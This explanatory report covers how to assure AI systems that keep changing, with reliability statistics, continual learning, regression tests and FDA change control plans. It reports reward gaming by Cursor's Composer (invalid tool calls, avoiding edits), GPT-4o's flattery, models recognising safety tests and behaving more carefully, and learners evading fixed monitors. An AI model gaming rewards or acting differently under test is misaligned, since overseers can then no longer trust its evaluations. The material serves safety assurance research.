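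A model whose answers vary can still satisfy a claim that its failure rate is below a given limit. Xin and colleagues gave an open-weight Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, with ordinary serving and no random choice of tokens. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but the share of correct answers barely changed (93.7%, 93.9% and 94.0%). This variation hardly matters to a claim about how often the model is right, but it matters a great deal if each answer is a separate decision that somebody may later have to justify, as in Suzuki's medical device assessments.

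Randomness can reduce errors. Suppose two models are each wrong 1% of the time. One always fails on the same 1% of questions, and the other has an independent 1% chance of failing each time it answers. If a product queries each model three times and takes the majority answer, the first is still wrong 1% of the time. The second is wrong only when at least two of its three answers are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Real models fall between these two because they are much more likely to fail on hard questions, so repeated queries help less than this. Users can still take disagreement between the answers as a sign of uncertainty.

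A measured failure rate remains useful only while the distribution of answers stays the same, so the owner has to keep checking that it does. Testing on a single day may not be enough. In Suzuki's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash was tested on two days and gave the same verdict in all five runs of every prompt on each day, but a few verdicts differed between the days.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) advises engineers to decide whether they need identical text or stable performance, since exact replay requires recording details such as the batching policy and the state of the server's cache. A company could use ordinary serving for its customers and a repeatable mode for regression tests and investigations. But the two modes do their arithmetic differently, so the company would not be testing quite the same configuration its customers use. It would still need to run some tests many times on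 the live system.

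## Can a system that keeps learning have a fixed release?

A measured failure rate is useful only while the model stays the same, and a system that learns from its users may soon change. Whether it can still have a fixed release depends on what the learning changes and when.

Most developers train a model, freeze it, test it and deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that freezing is easy to overlook, although the tests depend on it. Developers may collect user feedback, but they save it for scheduled retraining, which produces the next version. A model could instead update its weights during use. Or the weights could stay fixed while the surrounding software builds up a memory, such as notes from past conversations or a store of documents, and adds the relevant parts to the model's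 input.

| Form of learning | What the owner can identify | What the owner can copy | What the owner can restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Each version's weights | The whole file | Any version the owner kept |
| Weight updates during use | The weights at one moment, if someone records them | A snapshot, which is soon out of date | An earlier snapshot, losing everything learned since |
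| Fixed weights with a growing memory | The weights, and the memory's contents at one moment | Both, though the memory may hold private data | The whole memory, or the memory without one bad entry |

Memory is the easiest of these to repair. Someone can delete a stored document that turns out to be harmful, whereas the Oxford researchers say nobody knows a reliable way to remove one harmful lesson from a model's weights. Even so, if the system has already written itself a general rule based on the document, the rule may remain after the document is deleted.

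A system's behaviour can change even when its model's weights are fixed. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, connected two frozen models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, to a memory that turned the outcome of each task into written rules. With the memory empty, the systems did about as well as versions that could not learn. Their success rates rose as the memory filled, so a test with an empty memory would have measured only their initial performance. If every customer has a separate memory, there are also as many configurations as customers. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for controlling deployed language models, calls a memory with no policy "uncontrolled persistence". It recommends changing the weights less often than the memory, and running regression tests when the weights change.

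Some designs fall in between. *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) describes memory modules made of weights that change during use. An owner could copy and restore such a module, but could not read through it and delete an entry.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network that learns a new task can abruptly lose the ability to do an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a courier company's model predicts how many hours late a parcel will be. It has one weight for snow and one for night, and predicts the sum of the weights that apply. Task A is to predict delays for daytime deliveries in snow, which arrive an hour late. Training sets the snow weight to 1 and leaves the night weight at 0, because the data includes no night deliveries.

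Task B is snow at night, when the roads are empty and parcels arrive on time. The model predicts 1 + 0 = 1 hour, which is wrong. Training on task B alone lowers both weights equally until the prediction is right:

Snow at night: 0.5 + (−0.5) = 0 hours

Snow in the daytime: 0.5 hours

The model now gets task A wrong. Weights of 1 and −1 would have been right for both tasks, but training did not favor them because the data no longer included any daytime deliveries.

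One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. With both kinds of delivery in the training data, only 1 and −1 fit. But the set of old examples grows as the model learns more.

Another remedy penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the best-known version, now ten years old:

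loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) × sum of Fᵢ × (new weightᵢ − old weightᵢ)²

Here λ sets how much the old task counts, and Fᵢ estimates how important weight i was to it. In the courier's model, F is 1 for snow and 0 for night, since the night weight had no effect on daytime deliveries. The penalty keeps the snow weight at 1 and lets the night weight fall to −1. If the penalty protected both weights equally, with λ at 2 and half the squared error as the loss, they would settle at 0.75 and −0.25, and both predictions would be wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried their method on a program trained on ten Atari games in turn. The program learned to play several of the games with the penalty, but never more than one without it.

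The company could also freeze both weights and add a separate module that subtracts an hour on snowy nights. This could not change the daytime predictions, as long as the system reliably used the module only on snowy nights.

A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its other abilities, with "no firewall" between them, as the Oxford researchers put it. A model that forgets old skills could therefore forget its safety training too.

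### What recent experiments achieved

Language models still forget badly under ordinary training. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a small model 1,000 new facts one after another, then tested it on older general knowledge. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with a LoRA adapter. The drop was only 11% when the model had a million memory slots and each training step changed just 500 of them. The method picks slots that the model uses heavily for the new fact but seldom for ordinary text.

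Replay has become easier, because a language model can generate the old examples itself. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues taught a tiny model to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and do a form of clock arithmetic, in that order. Ordinary training wiped out each earlier skill. When they had the model write practice problems for the old tasks before each new one, it forgot nothing. But replay could not help a model that had no spare capacity. A small model trained on a very large amount of text could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

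In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher sees a worked example, and training moves the student's own answers towards what the teacher would have written. A model with 7 billion weights learned three skills in sequence this way and largely kept the earlier ones, although the researchers say some loss of older abilities remains.

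The result seems to depend on the kind of change the model has to absorb. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods, including an adapted version of this one, on one model. The adapted version was the only method that finished at or above the starting score on each of three unrelated tasks. In the next test, which used Wikipedia facts that had changed from month to month, its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning did better with the changed facts but did badly when the rewards were noisy, and none of the eight methods handled every kind of change.

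Two of the methods rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights, and they also showed forgetting. One improved the model's answers to financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the method was then applied to biology.

No leading language model appears to update its weights while people use it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude's apparent memory of a user is a separate database, and Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, describes deployed models as "largely static". Google's researchers want to change this. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that alternates between taking in new information and "sleeping", when it moves recent lessons into more stable weights. The end of each sleep would be a natural time to copy and test the model.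 But other parts of it would keep changing while it was awake, so the test results would start to go out of date as soon as it was back in use.

### How users become developers

Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor, is the closest thing to a well-documented product that keeps learning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026.

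1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people working with the current version.
2. It turns their reactions, such as a dissatisfied reply, into rewards.
3. It adjusts all of the model's weights to earn more reward.
4. It runs a set of tests and deploys the new version if it finds no significant regressions.

The weights stay fixed while each version is in service, so this is scheduled retraining on a very short schedule.

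A change to the Shuttle's software needed a formal request, but a programmer can help shape the next version of Composer just by complaining about its work, probably without thinking about it. The rules that turn such reactions into rewards therefore serve partly as a requirements document, and Cursor twice got them wrong.

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 point and failure loses 1, a task with an 80% chance of failure is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, while a discarded example is worth 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

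Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of replies with edits had begun to fall, and it changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, since people trying to get work done will object. This is true of faults that users notice, but it would not have helped much with GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, which users had rewarded with thumbs-up ratings. Cursor reports that in a comparison test, users sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies and kept slightly more of the model's edits, but it does not say how many new versions failed its tests.

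Nobody was attacking Composer, but Transformer warns that malicious users could easily make a model racist if it updated on every piece of feedback. They might not need many accounts. If 20 honest people a day ask about an obscure medicine, 100 fake users could dominate what the model learns about it while barely affecting its average scores. Honest users can do damage too. The Oxford researchers imagine a coding assistant that learns to give in over thousands of conversations because users often object, usually for legitimate reasons, when it refuses a request.

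### Releasing snapshots one by one

The most familiar way to assure a system that keeps learning is to stop it at intervals, copy it, and treat each copy as a release. The owner must then show that the copy in service is the one that passed its tests, that it no longer learns, and that a few hours of testing can find the faults that matter.

Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose the tests cannot detect a drop of 0.1 percentage points, and the owner compares each version only with the one before. At four releases a day, a model could lose 12 points in a month without failing a test. The owner should therefore also compare each version with a fixed, older baseline, which might catch changes like Composer's gradual move away from editing.

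Test conversations also have to stay out of the training data. The Oxford researchers warn that otherwise the model may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

### Approving the learning procedure

An owner could instead seek approval for the system's learning procedure and for limits on how far the system can change. Some regulators already allow this in a restricted form. It requires much stronger proof, because the owner has to show that the system would remain safe after learning from any data the procedure might accept, including data from an attacker.

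*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows what limits on a model's weights can and cannot guarantee. Each weight in the released model has one of 16 permitted values. If a weight is released at 0.2 and the neighboring permitted values are 0.1 and 0.3, learning may move it only between 0.15 and 0.25. Any value in that range rounds to 0.2, so rounding the weights always restores the original release. Such an update is a minor version, which the owner can remove at will. When the weights have little room left to move within their ranges, the owner rounds them to a new set of permitted values and declares a major version.

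The restoration worked almost perfectly. In two long runs, a single weight out of 1.4 billion strayed outside its range, and scheduling major versions prevented this. But the model's behaviour could still change substantially while its weights stayed within their ranges. Over a cycle of six updates, the score on one common-sense test fell by 13.7 points. When the researchers forced the weights from a training run that had gone wrong back inside their ranges, the model could still barely predict text. Liu and colleagues claim only that the owner can always get back to the version that passed its tests, not that those tests apply to the updated model.

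NASA's launch-day wind updates also relied on a procedure approved in advance, but each value they changed had a name, a meaning and a range, and engineers used a set of launch rules to judge the finished trajectory. NASA could reject a bad trajectory and postpone the launch, so it did not have to prove that every wind would produce a good one. A learner's weights have no such meanings, and its owner has no complete list of rules to check them against. Some users also try to mislead the learner, a problem NASA did not face with the wind.

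### A fixed monitor around the learner

The owner could also let the model change freely and put a fixed safeguard around it that blocks dangerous outputs. The assurance argument would then depend mainly on the safeguard. The owner would have to show that the safeguard detects every serious danger in time, that the model cannot alter or bypass it, and that the system remains safe after an output is blocked.

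This is most promising where people can define danger in numbers, such as a maximum speed for a robot arm. A fixed test for bad medical advice is harder to write. The learner may also come to produce harmful answers that the monitor misses. If blocked answers reduce reward and undetected harmful answers do not, training will favour the undetected ones, much as it favoured Composer's broken tool calls.

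The Oxford researchers suggest building models with a stable part for safety behaviour and a separate part that learns. They would also like to check after each update that the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still there, but they say mature tools for this do not yet exist.

Intervening can also be unsafe. A Shuttle crew could switch to the backup software, but a medical chatbot's monitor can usually only withhold the answer, which could endanger a user asking what to do about an overdose.

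## How much test evidence survives an update?

Test results can go out of date when a system keeps learning, but they can also stop applying to software that nobody has changed. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. Craig puts the loss at $370 million. The software that failed came from Ariane 4. According to the journalist Furniss, the unit containing it had flown on 57 successful launches.

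### Ariane 501

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the rocket's two identical inertial units, which measured its motion. Before lift-off, a routine in their software aligned each unit and calculated a number related to horizontal velocity. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that engineers could restart the countdown after a brief late hold without realigning the units, which took at least 45 minutes. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

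The routine converted its number to a format with a maximum value of 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit. Both units then shut down, as their specification required. The main computer treated diagnostic data from one of them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

Engineers had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables that might cause one. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed that each had a physical limit or a wide safety margin. For the variable that failed, this was true on Ariane 4's trajectory. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit on it. Simulations of the whole flight used a model instead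 of the real unit, partly because engineers considered the unit already qualified. After the accident, a simulation with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

The 57 flights were good evidence about the unit on an Ariane 4. Test evidence applies to a system in a particular environment, and a change to either can invalidate it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board therefore recommended identifying every unstated assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive and checking each against the equipment's limits.

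A language model's environment is largely what its users ask. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A product's accuracy should be about 87% if nine in ten of its questions resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, but about 59% if those proportions are reversed. A hospital that opened its staff chatbot to patients could see a similar change in accuracy without updating anything.

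### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

A run of 3,000 tests without a failure supports a failure rate of no more than about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, all 3,000 tests would pass less than 5% of the time. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. By the same rule, Ariane 4's 57 launches support a limit of only about 5% per launch, even for another Ariane 4.

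The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use, that they are independent, and that somebody notices every failure. If the 3,000 tests are 300 questions asked ten times each, and the model nearly always does equally well on the repeats, they provide little more evidence than 300 tests, and the limit rises to about 1%. If the person or program marking the answers misses half the failures, the limit after 3,000 apparent passes rises to 0.2%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops estimates that remain cautious without assuming independence.

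### Carrying evidence to a new version

In this formula, n counts tests of one version, so it resets to zero after an update. An owner who adds 100 tests of the new version to 3,000 of the old one assumes that both versions have the same failure rate, which is what the tests were supposed to show.

The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past service as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). Salako and his colleagues consider this too strict, because a small change rarely ruins a system's reliability and the old record is still relevant. It is difficult to work out how relevant the record is.

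*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to judge how much test evidence survives an update. Bayesian methods start from a person's beliefs and revise them as evidence arrives, but they normally require a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could justify. This method needs only a few beliefs and calculates the worst result consistent with them.

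Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails at most 0.1% of the time, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The probability that both beliefs are true is at least 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. In the worst case, the new version fails 0.1% of the time if they are both true and every time if they are not, which gives an expected failure rate of:

0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 11%

Failure-free tests of the new version soon bring this down. For comparison, the last column shows the estimate of an assessor who ignores the old version and starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely.

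| Clean tests of the new version | Worst case, using the old version's record | Ignoring the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.010% |

The old record helps most when the new version has had few tests. It can't bring the worst case below 0.1%, because the assessor has given no reason to think either version is better than that. The figures in the last column keep falling, but their starting assumption may be hard to defend. Littlewood and colleagues get below 0.1% by assigning some probability to the old version being perfect. That may be reasonable for a simple program that shuts down a reactor, but not for a language model that answers open-ended questions.

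They also warn that even an assessor who is certain the new version is better should not reuse the old version's range of likely failure rates unchanged as the starting point for the new one, although doing so seems cautious. An improvement may turn a bad system that would soon fail its tests into a mediocre one that passes them.

All of this depends on the assessor's 90% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues describe several grounds for such confidence. One of the strongest is that the new version is the old one with an independent safety device added, so it should fail only where the old one did. Another is that engineers have removed known defects. The assessor's remaining doubt should then reflect how often similar repairs have made things worse.

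Adding an output filter without changing the weights is like adding a safety device, provided the only failure that matters is a harmful answer getting through. Retraining is much harder to justify in either way, because even good updates bring negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right. A developer's confidence would have to come mainly from the record of its earlier updates, which is useful only if the next update is similar.

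### Comparing two versions case by case

An owner can learn more from a limited number of tests by running both versions on the same cases and comparing the results one by one. Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 810.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 770 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 160 |

The update fixed 40 cases and broke 30. The average rose by one percentage point, but users of the new version may encounter 30 new failures.

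Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 930 cases on which the versions did equally well, because they give no information about which version is better. If the versions were equally accurate, each of the other 70 cases would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's measure is:

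(40 − 30)² / (40 + 30) = 100/70 ≈ 1.43

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so 1.43 is weak evidence of a difference. A fair coin tossed 70 times gives a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 about 28% of the time. If the update had fixed 12 cases and broken 2, the average would also have risen by one point, but the measure would be 100/14, or about 7.1. The improvement would then probably be real.

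Pairing the cases also makes small losses easier to detect. Kübler and colleagues estimate that, for typical compressed language models, treating the two scores as separate measurements overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. With paired tests, they could detect a 0.3% drop in accuracy. They also recommend leaving out cases that are unlikely to change. This saves time, but the remaining cases can't be used to estimate how often the model fails in use. An owner should also run the old version twice and compare the results, since rounding differences can flip some answers without any update.

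A result that could be due to chance does not show that two versions are equally good. In the example, the true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.6.

The test also gives every case the same weight. The 40 fixes might only correct clumsy sentences, while one of the 30 breaks might be an answer that tells a patient to double a dose. Someone can read all 30 breaks, and an owner can refuse a release because of one of them. For larger tests, Zhao suggests setting a separate limit for serious failures. In a made-up example, a customer-service model may go into use only if the 95% upper limit on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. The measured rate is 1.8%, but the upper limit is 2.9%, so the owner should not accept the model yet.

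How often a fault causes failures matters as much as how severe they are. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, one newly wrong answer to a question users ask every day could outweigh 40 corrected answers to questions nobody asks.

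### Small losses that add up

Because tests are never perfectly precise, release rules often allow a new version to be slightly worse than the old one. Over repeated updates, these small losses can add up to a gradual decline, which drug researchers call "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies how this could happen in medical software.

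They simulated a diagnostic program with two measures of quality. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients it correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lowered neither by more than five percentage points. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the next update did the reverse. If both measures start at 90%, they change like this:

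| Updates so far | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 91.25% |
| 2 | 88.75% | 88.75% |
| 8 | 85% | 85% |
| 20 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Each update is acceptable compared with the one before, but after 20 updates the program misses more than twice as many sick patients. The program consistently deteriorated in this way when Feng and colleagues compared each proposed update only with the latest approved version.

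Comparing each version with the original instead would have stopped this decline at the second update, which is worse than the original on both measures. But if the program has improved a great deal since its first release, an update can undo most of that improvement and still beat the original. In a simulation where the proposed updates alternately improved and declined, this rule performed badly, and the quality of the approved versions rose and fell. Feng and colleagues recommend policies that compare each proposal with every version approved so far.

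Repeated testing also gives bad updates more chances to pass by luck. If each of 20 unacceptable updates has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One of the recommended policies therefore limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over a window of 15 time steps. Each new test counts toward that limit until it leaves the window.

In the simulations, these policies controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates. When good and bad proposals alternated, however, comparing each proposal only with the latest version gave the highest average performance, because its tests were less strict. The guarantees also assume that the patient population stays much the same over time. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for policies that would still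 work when the population changes.

### Using the same test again

Feng and colleagues can limit errors in this way only because they test each update on newly collected data. Many developers reuse the same test set, and its results become less trustworthy as the developers base more choices on them.

Suppose a developer trains 20 candidate models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 questions. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 scores will be about 82.4% on average, by chance alone. The developer releases that model and reports an improvement of 2.4 points, but it would score about 80% on new questions. Similar models tend to make similar errors, which reduces this inflation, but studying the failed questions before training the next candidate can increase it.

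Old questions can still be used to check whether a known fault has come back. Estimating the failure rate requires questions that didn't influence the training or the choice of model. An owner can keep a secret set of questions for the final decision and replace it after a few releases. Feng and colleagues also mention methods from machine-learning competitions, where many entrants submit models to the same test. These methods borrow from differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much each published result reveals about the underlying data.

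### Models that recognise a test

A secret test set is less useful if the model can detect that it is being tested. In 2026, developers and outside testers reported that leading language models often considered whether they were being tested during safety tests, sometimes in most of them. The 3/n rule assumes that tests resemble use, and a model that behaves differently when it identifies a likely test breaks that assumption, much as Ariane 5's trajectory did. The reports do not prove that the models would behave worse in real use.

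Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 80% of them as tests and behaves more carefully on those. Only the other 600 are evidence about its normal behaviour, and they support an upper limit of 0.5% on its failure rate rather than 0.1%. The testers may not know which 600 they are, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

An update can also make a model better at recognising tests, which distorts the comparison between versions. Suppose both versions misbehave in 2% of the tests they do not recognise and in none of the tests they recognise. The old version recognises half the tests and the new one recognises 90%. The measured failure rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, so the new version seems five times safer, but users would see no difference. Testers should check whether recognition has changed before they accept a better safety score. They can also rerun recorded requests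 from real users, which are harder to distinguish from normal work, and keep measuring failures after release.

### Keeping a safety case up to date

A safety case, or assurance argument, has to change with the system, and engineers have begun to develop methods for updating one without starting again. Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, start with the evidence for an argument and work up to its main claim, checking at each step what the changed system still supports. If someone has already analysed how the change affects a piece of evidence, engineers can use that analysis. If not, they can repeat the check when it takes little effort. Evidence that is expensive to replace, such as tests in a physical laboratory, is harder to deal with.

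*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes labelling each claim in advance with the effort needed to renew its evidence. After a change, engineers reopen the affected claims and rank them by that effort and by importance to safety. Software can rerun the checks that take little effort, while people review the most important claims.

Both methods, like the Shuttle's rule for unchanged functions, rely on knowing what a change affects, so every claim about how the model behaves needs to be checked again when its weights change. Claims about the rest of the system may still hold, and some of the materials for testing it may still be usable.

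| Evidence | After new weights | After a change of users or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of limits outside the model, such as a tool that cannot change a prescription | Reuse, if the limit is unchanged | Reuse, but check that the limit is still suitable |
| Test questions with expert answers | Reuse those that stayed out of training | Keep those the new users might ask, and add others |
| Measured failure rates | Rerun the tests, and keep the old rates for comparison | Recalculate for the new mix of questions, if the old tests covered them |
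| An expert search that found no dangerous behaviour | Repeat, starting with the worst dangers | Repeat for the new uses |
| Findings about the model's internal workings | Discard, unless someone confirms them in the new weights | Reuse with caution, since new questions may involve other parts of the model |

Recalculating a failure rate by giving old test results different weights takes little effort, but Zhao points out that it cannot make up for kinds of request that nobody tested.

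Safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are at an earlier stage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) included when and how developers should update a case after deployment among its questions for further research. Developers' safety policies answer part of that question. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes timetables for testing before deployment, during training and after deployment. Scheduled tests help to catch gradual change, but a developer can update a model the day after one, so changes also need to trigger tests.

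Lee and colleagues propose connecting safety cases to live measurements. Their software would update the case after every design change or test. A regulator or accredited outsider would check it, and a registry would keep each approved version. This would make it much easier to see which evidence belonged to which model. But a case could look current because its automatic scores are new, even though the expert tests behind its most important claims are several versions old.

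Those expert tests are often the most expensive to repeat. An owner who cannot afford them for every update can release updates less often, or narrow the claim until the remaining evidence supports it. For example, a hospital might immediately let an updated chatbot book appointments, but keep the old version for questions about medicines until pharmacists have tested the new one.

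## What do regulators require when learned software changes?

A hospital that runs its own chatbot can largely decide how much evidence from earlier versions to accept for a new one, but the maker of a medical device has to satisfy a regulator. Regulators' procedures usually date from a time when approved products seldom changed. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a significant change.

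A company that retrains its model four times a year could therefore need four new applications. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer describes future changes and their tests when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain, and the current edition dates from August 2025.

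The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal force. A company that departs from its plan would generally be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which the FDA can seize.

### What a change plan contains

A plan begins by describing the changes, which the FDA wants to be few, specific and testable. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a group of patients for whom there was little data before. The company also has to say how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will make each change, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

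The next part is the test protocol, which the FDA calls the modification protocol. It covers four subjects.

- Data: how the company will collect new examples and keep the test data away from the developers.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what will prompt a retraining.
- Performance: the measurements, statistical methods and pass marks, all chosen in advance.
- Updates: how the new version will reach users, what they will learn about it, and how the company will monitor it.

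The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. This guards against the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated. If a new version fails its tests, the company must record the failure and drop the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. The FDA also asks companies that reuse a test set how they will stop their developers from learning too much about it.

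The last part is the impact assessment, in which the company compares the original device with versions that each contain one change, describes the benefits and risks, and then considers how the changes interact and what their combined effect would be. OpenAI might have benefited from a similar exercise before its GPT-4o update of April 2025, which combined changes that had mostly looked beneficial separately. But a device maker writes its assessment before training any of the new models, so its account of combined effects is partly a forecast that only the tests in the protocol can check.

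### What still needs a new application

The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with a hypothetical intensive-care program that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies it detects stays within a set margin of the original figure. If a retrained model passes, the manufacturer can release it and update the label.

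Suppose retraining also lets the model predict instability before it begins. Doctors might value this more than fewer false alarms, but the manufacturer can't advertise it without a new application. Prediction would be a new claim in the assurance argument, and the plan the FDA approved contains no method for testing it.

A plan must keep the device within its intended use, and in most cases within the conditions and patients for which the FDA authorised it. Changing the plan itself will usually need a new application too.

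The FDA is willing to consider plans for devices that keep learning in use, including those that adapt to one hospital or one patient. It notes that these are more complex, suggests limiting how far automatic updates can go, and advises companies to discuss their ideas with it early. It does not say what limits would be enough. *In-Cell Learning* showed experimentally that limits on a model's weights may do little to limit its behaviour, so a manufacturer would probably have to state its limits in terms of tested performance.

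### Fibresolve

Fibresolve, a program made by Imvaria, examines lung CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of unknown cause. It reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", and specialists consider the result along with other evidence before deciding on invasive tests such as a biopsy.

The FDA had reservations about the first version. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes a test on 300 patients, 137 of whom had scans of the detailed type the program is meant for. On those 137, the program's sensitivity was 55% and its specificity 82%. Imvaria had compared the sensitivity with that of a panel of experts and the specificity with a fixed target of 80%. The FDA disagreed with this design. The panel was very cautious, with a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 95%, so each comparison used the standard that was easier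 to meet. The scans were also old, from 2005 to 2018. The FDA still authorised the program for its "small probable benefit", but required a further study with modern scans.

On 7 November 2025, the FDA cleared Fibresolve again, this time with a change plan. FDA records show that the agency received the application on 30 June. According to the public summary in FDA (2025), Imvaria may change the model's architecture, train it on new data, or add inputs such as the patient's age, sex and breathing tests. Each new version must perform about as well as the one before, or better, under the same statistical standards as the original.

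These three permissions cover most of the changes anyone could make to a model of this kind, so the plan seems to control Imvaria mainly through the tests rather than through the description of changes. The summary lists the same risk for all three, that the model could become less accurate or less able to handle new kinds of case, and the same remedy, running the tests. The full plan is not public and may be narrower.

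Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for Imvaria, describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026). Version 2 combines the old model with a new one that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the program uses version 1. The paper dates the plan to Fibresolve's original authorisation, but the FDA's documents show that Imvaria added it in 2025.

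They ran both versions on the same 300 patients as before.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly flagged, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it correctly not flagged, out of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |
| All correct results, out of 300 | 222 | 228 |

The versions agreed on 96.7% of the patients, so they disagreed on ten. Since version 2 was right six more times overall, it must have corrected eight of version 1's mistakes and made two new ones. Its negative flip rate was therefore 2 out of 222, or 0.9%, much lower than in most of the language model updates that Sheng and Lu measured. One likely reason is that version 2 still contains version 1.

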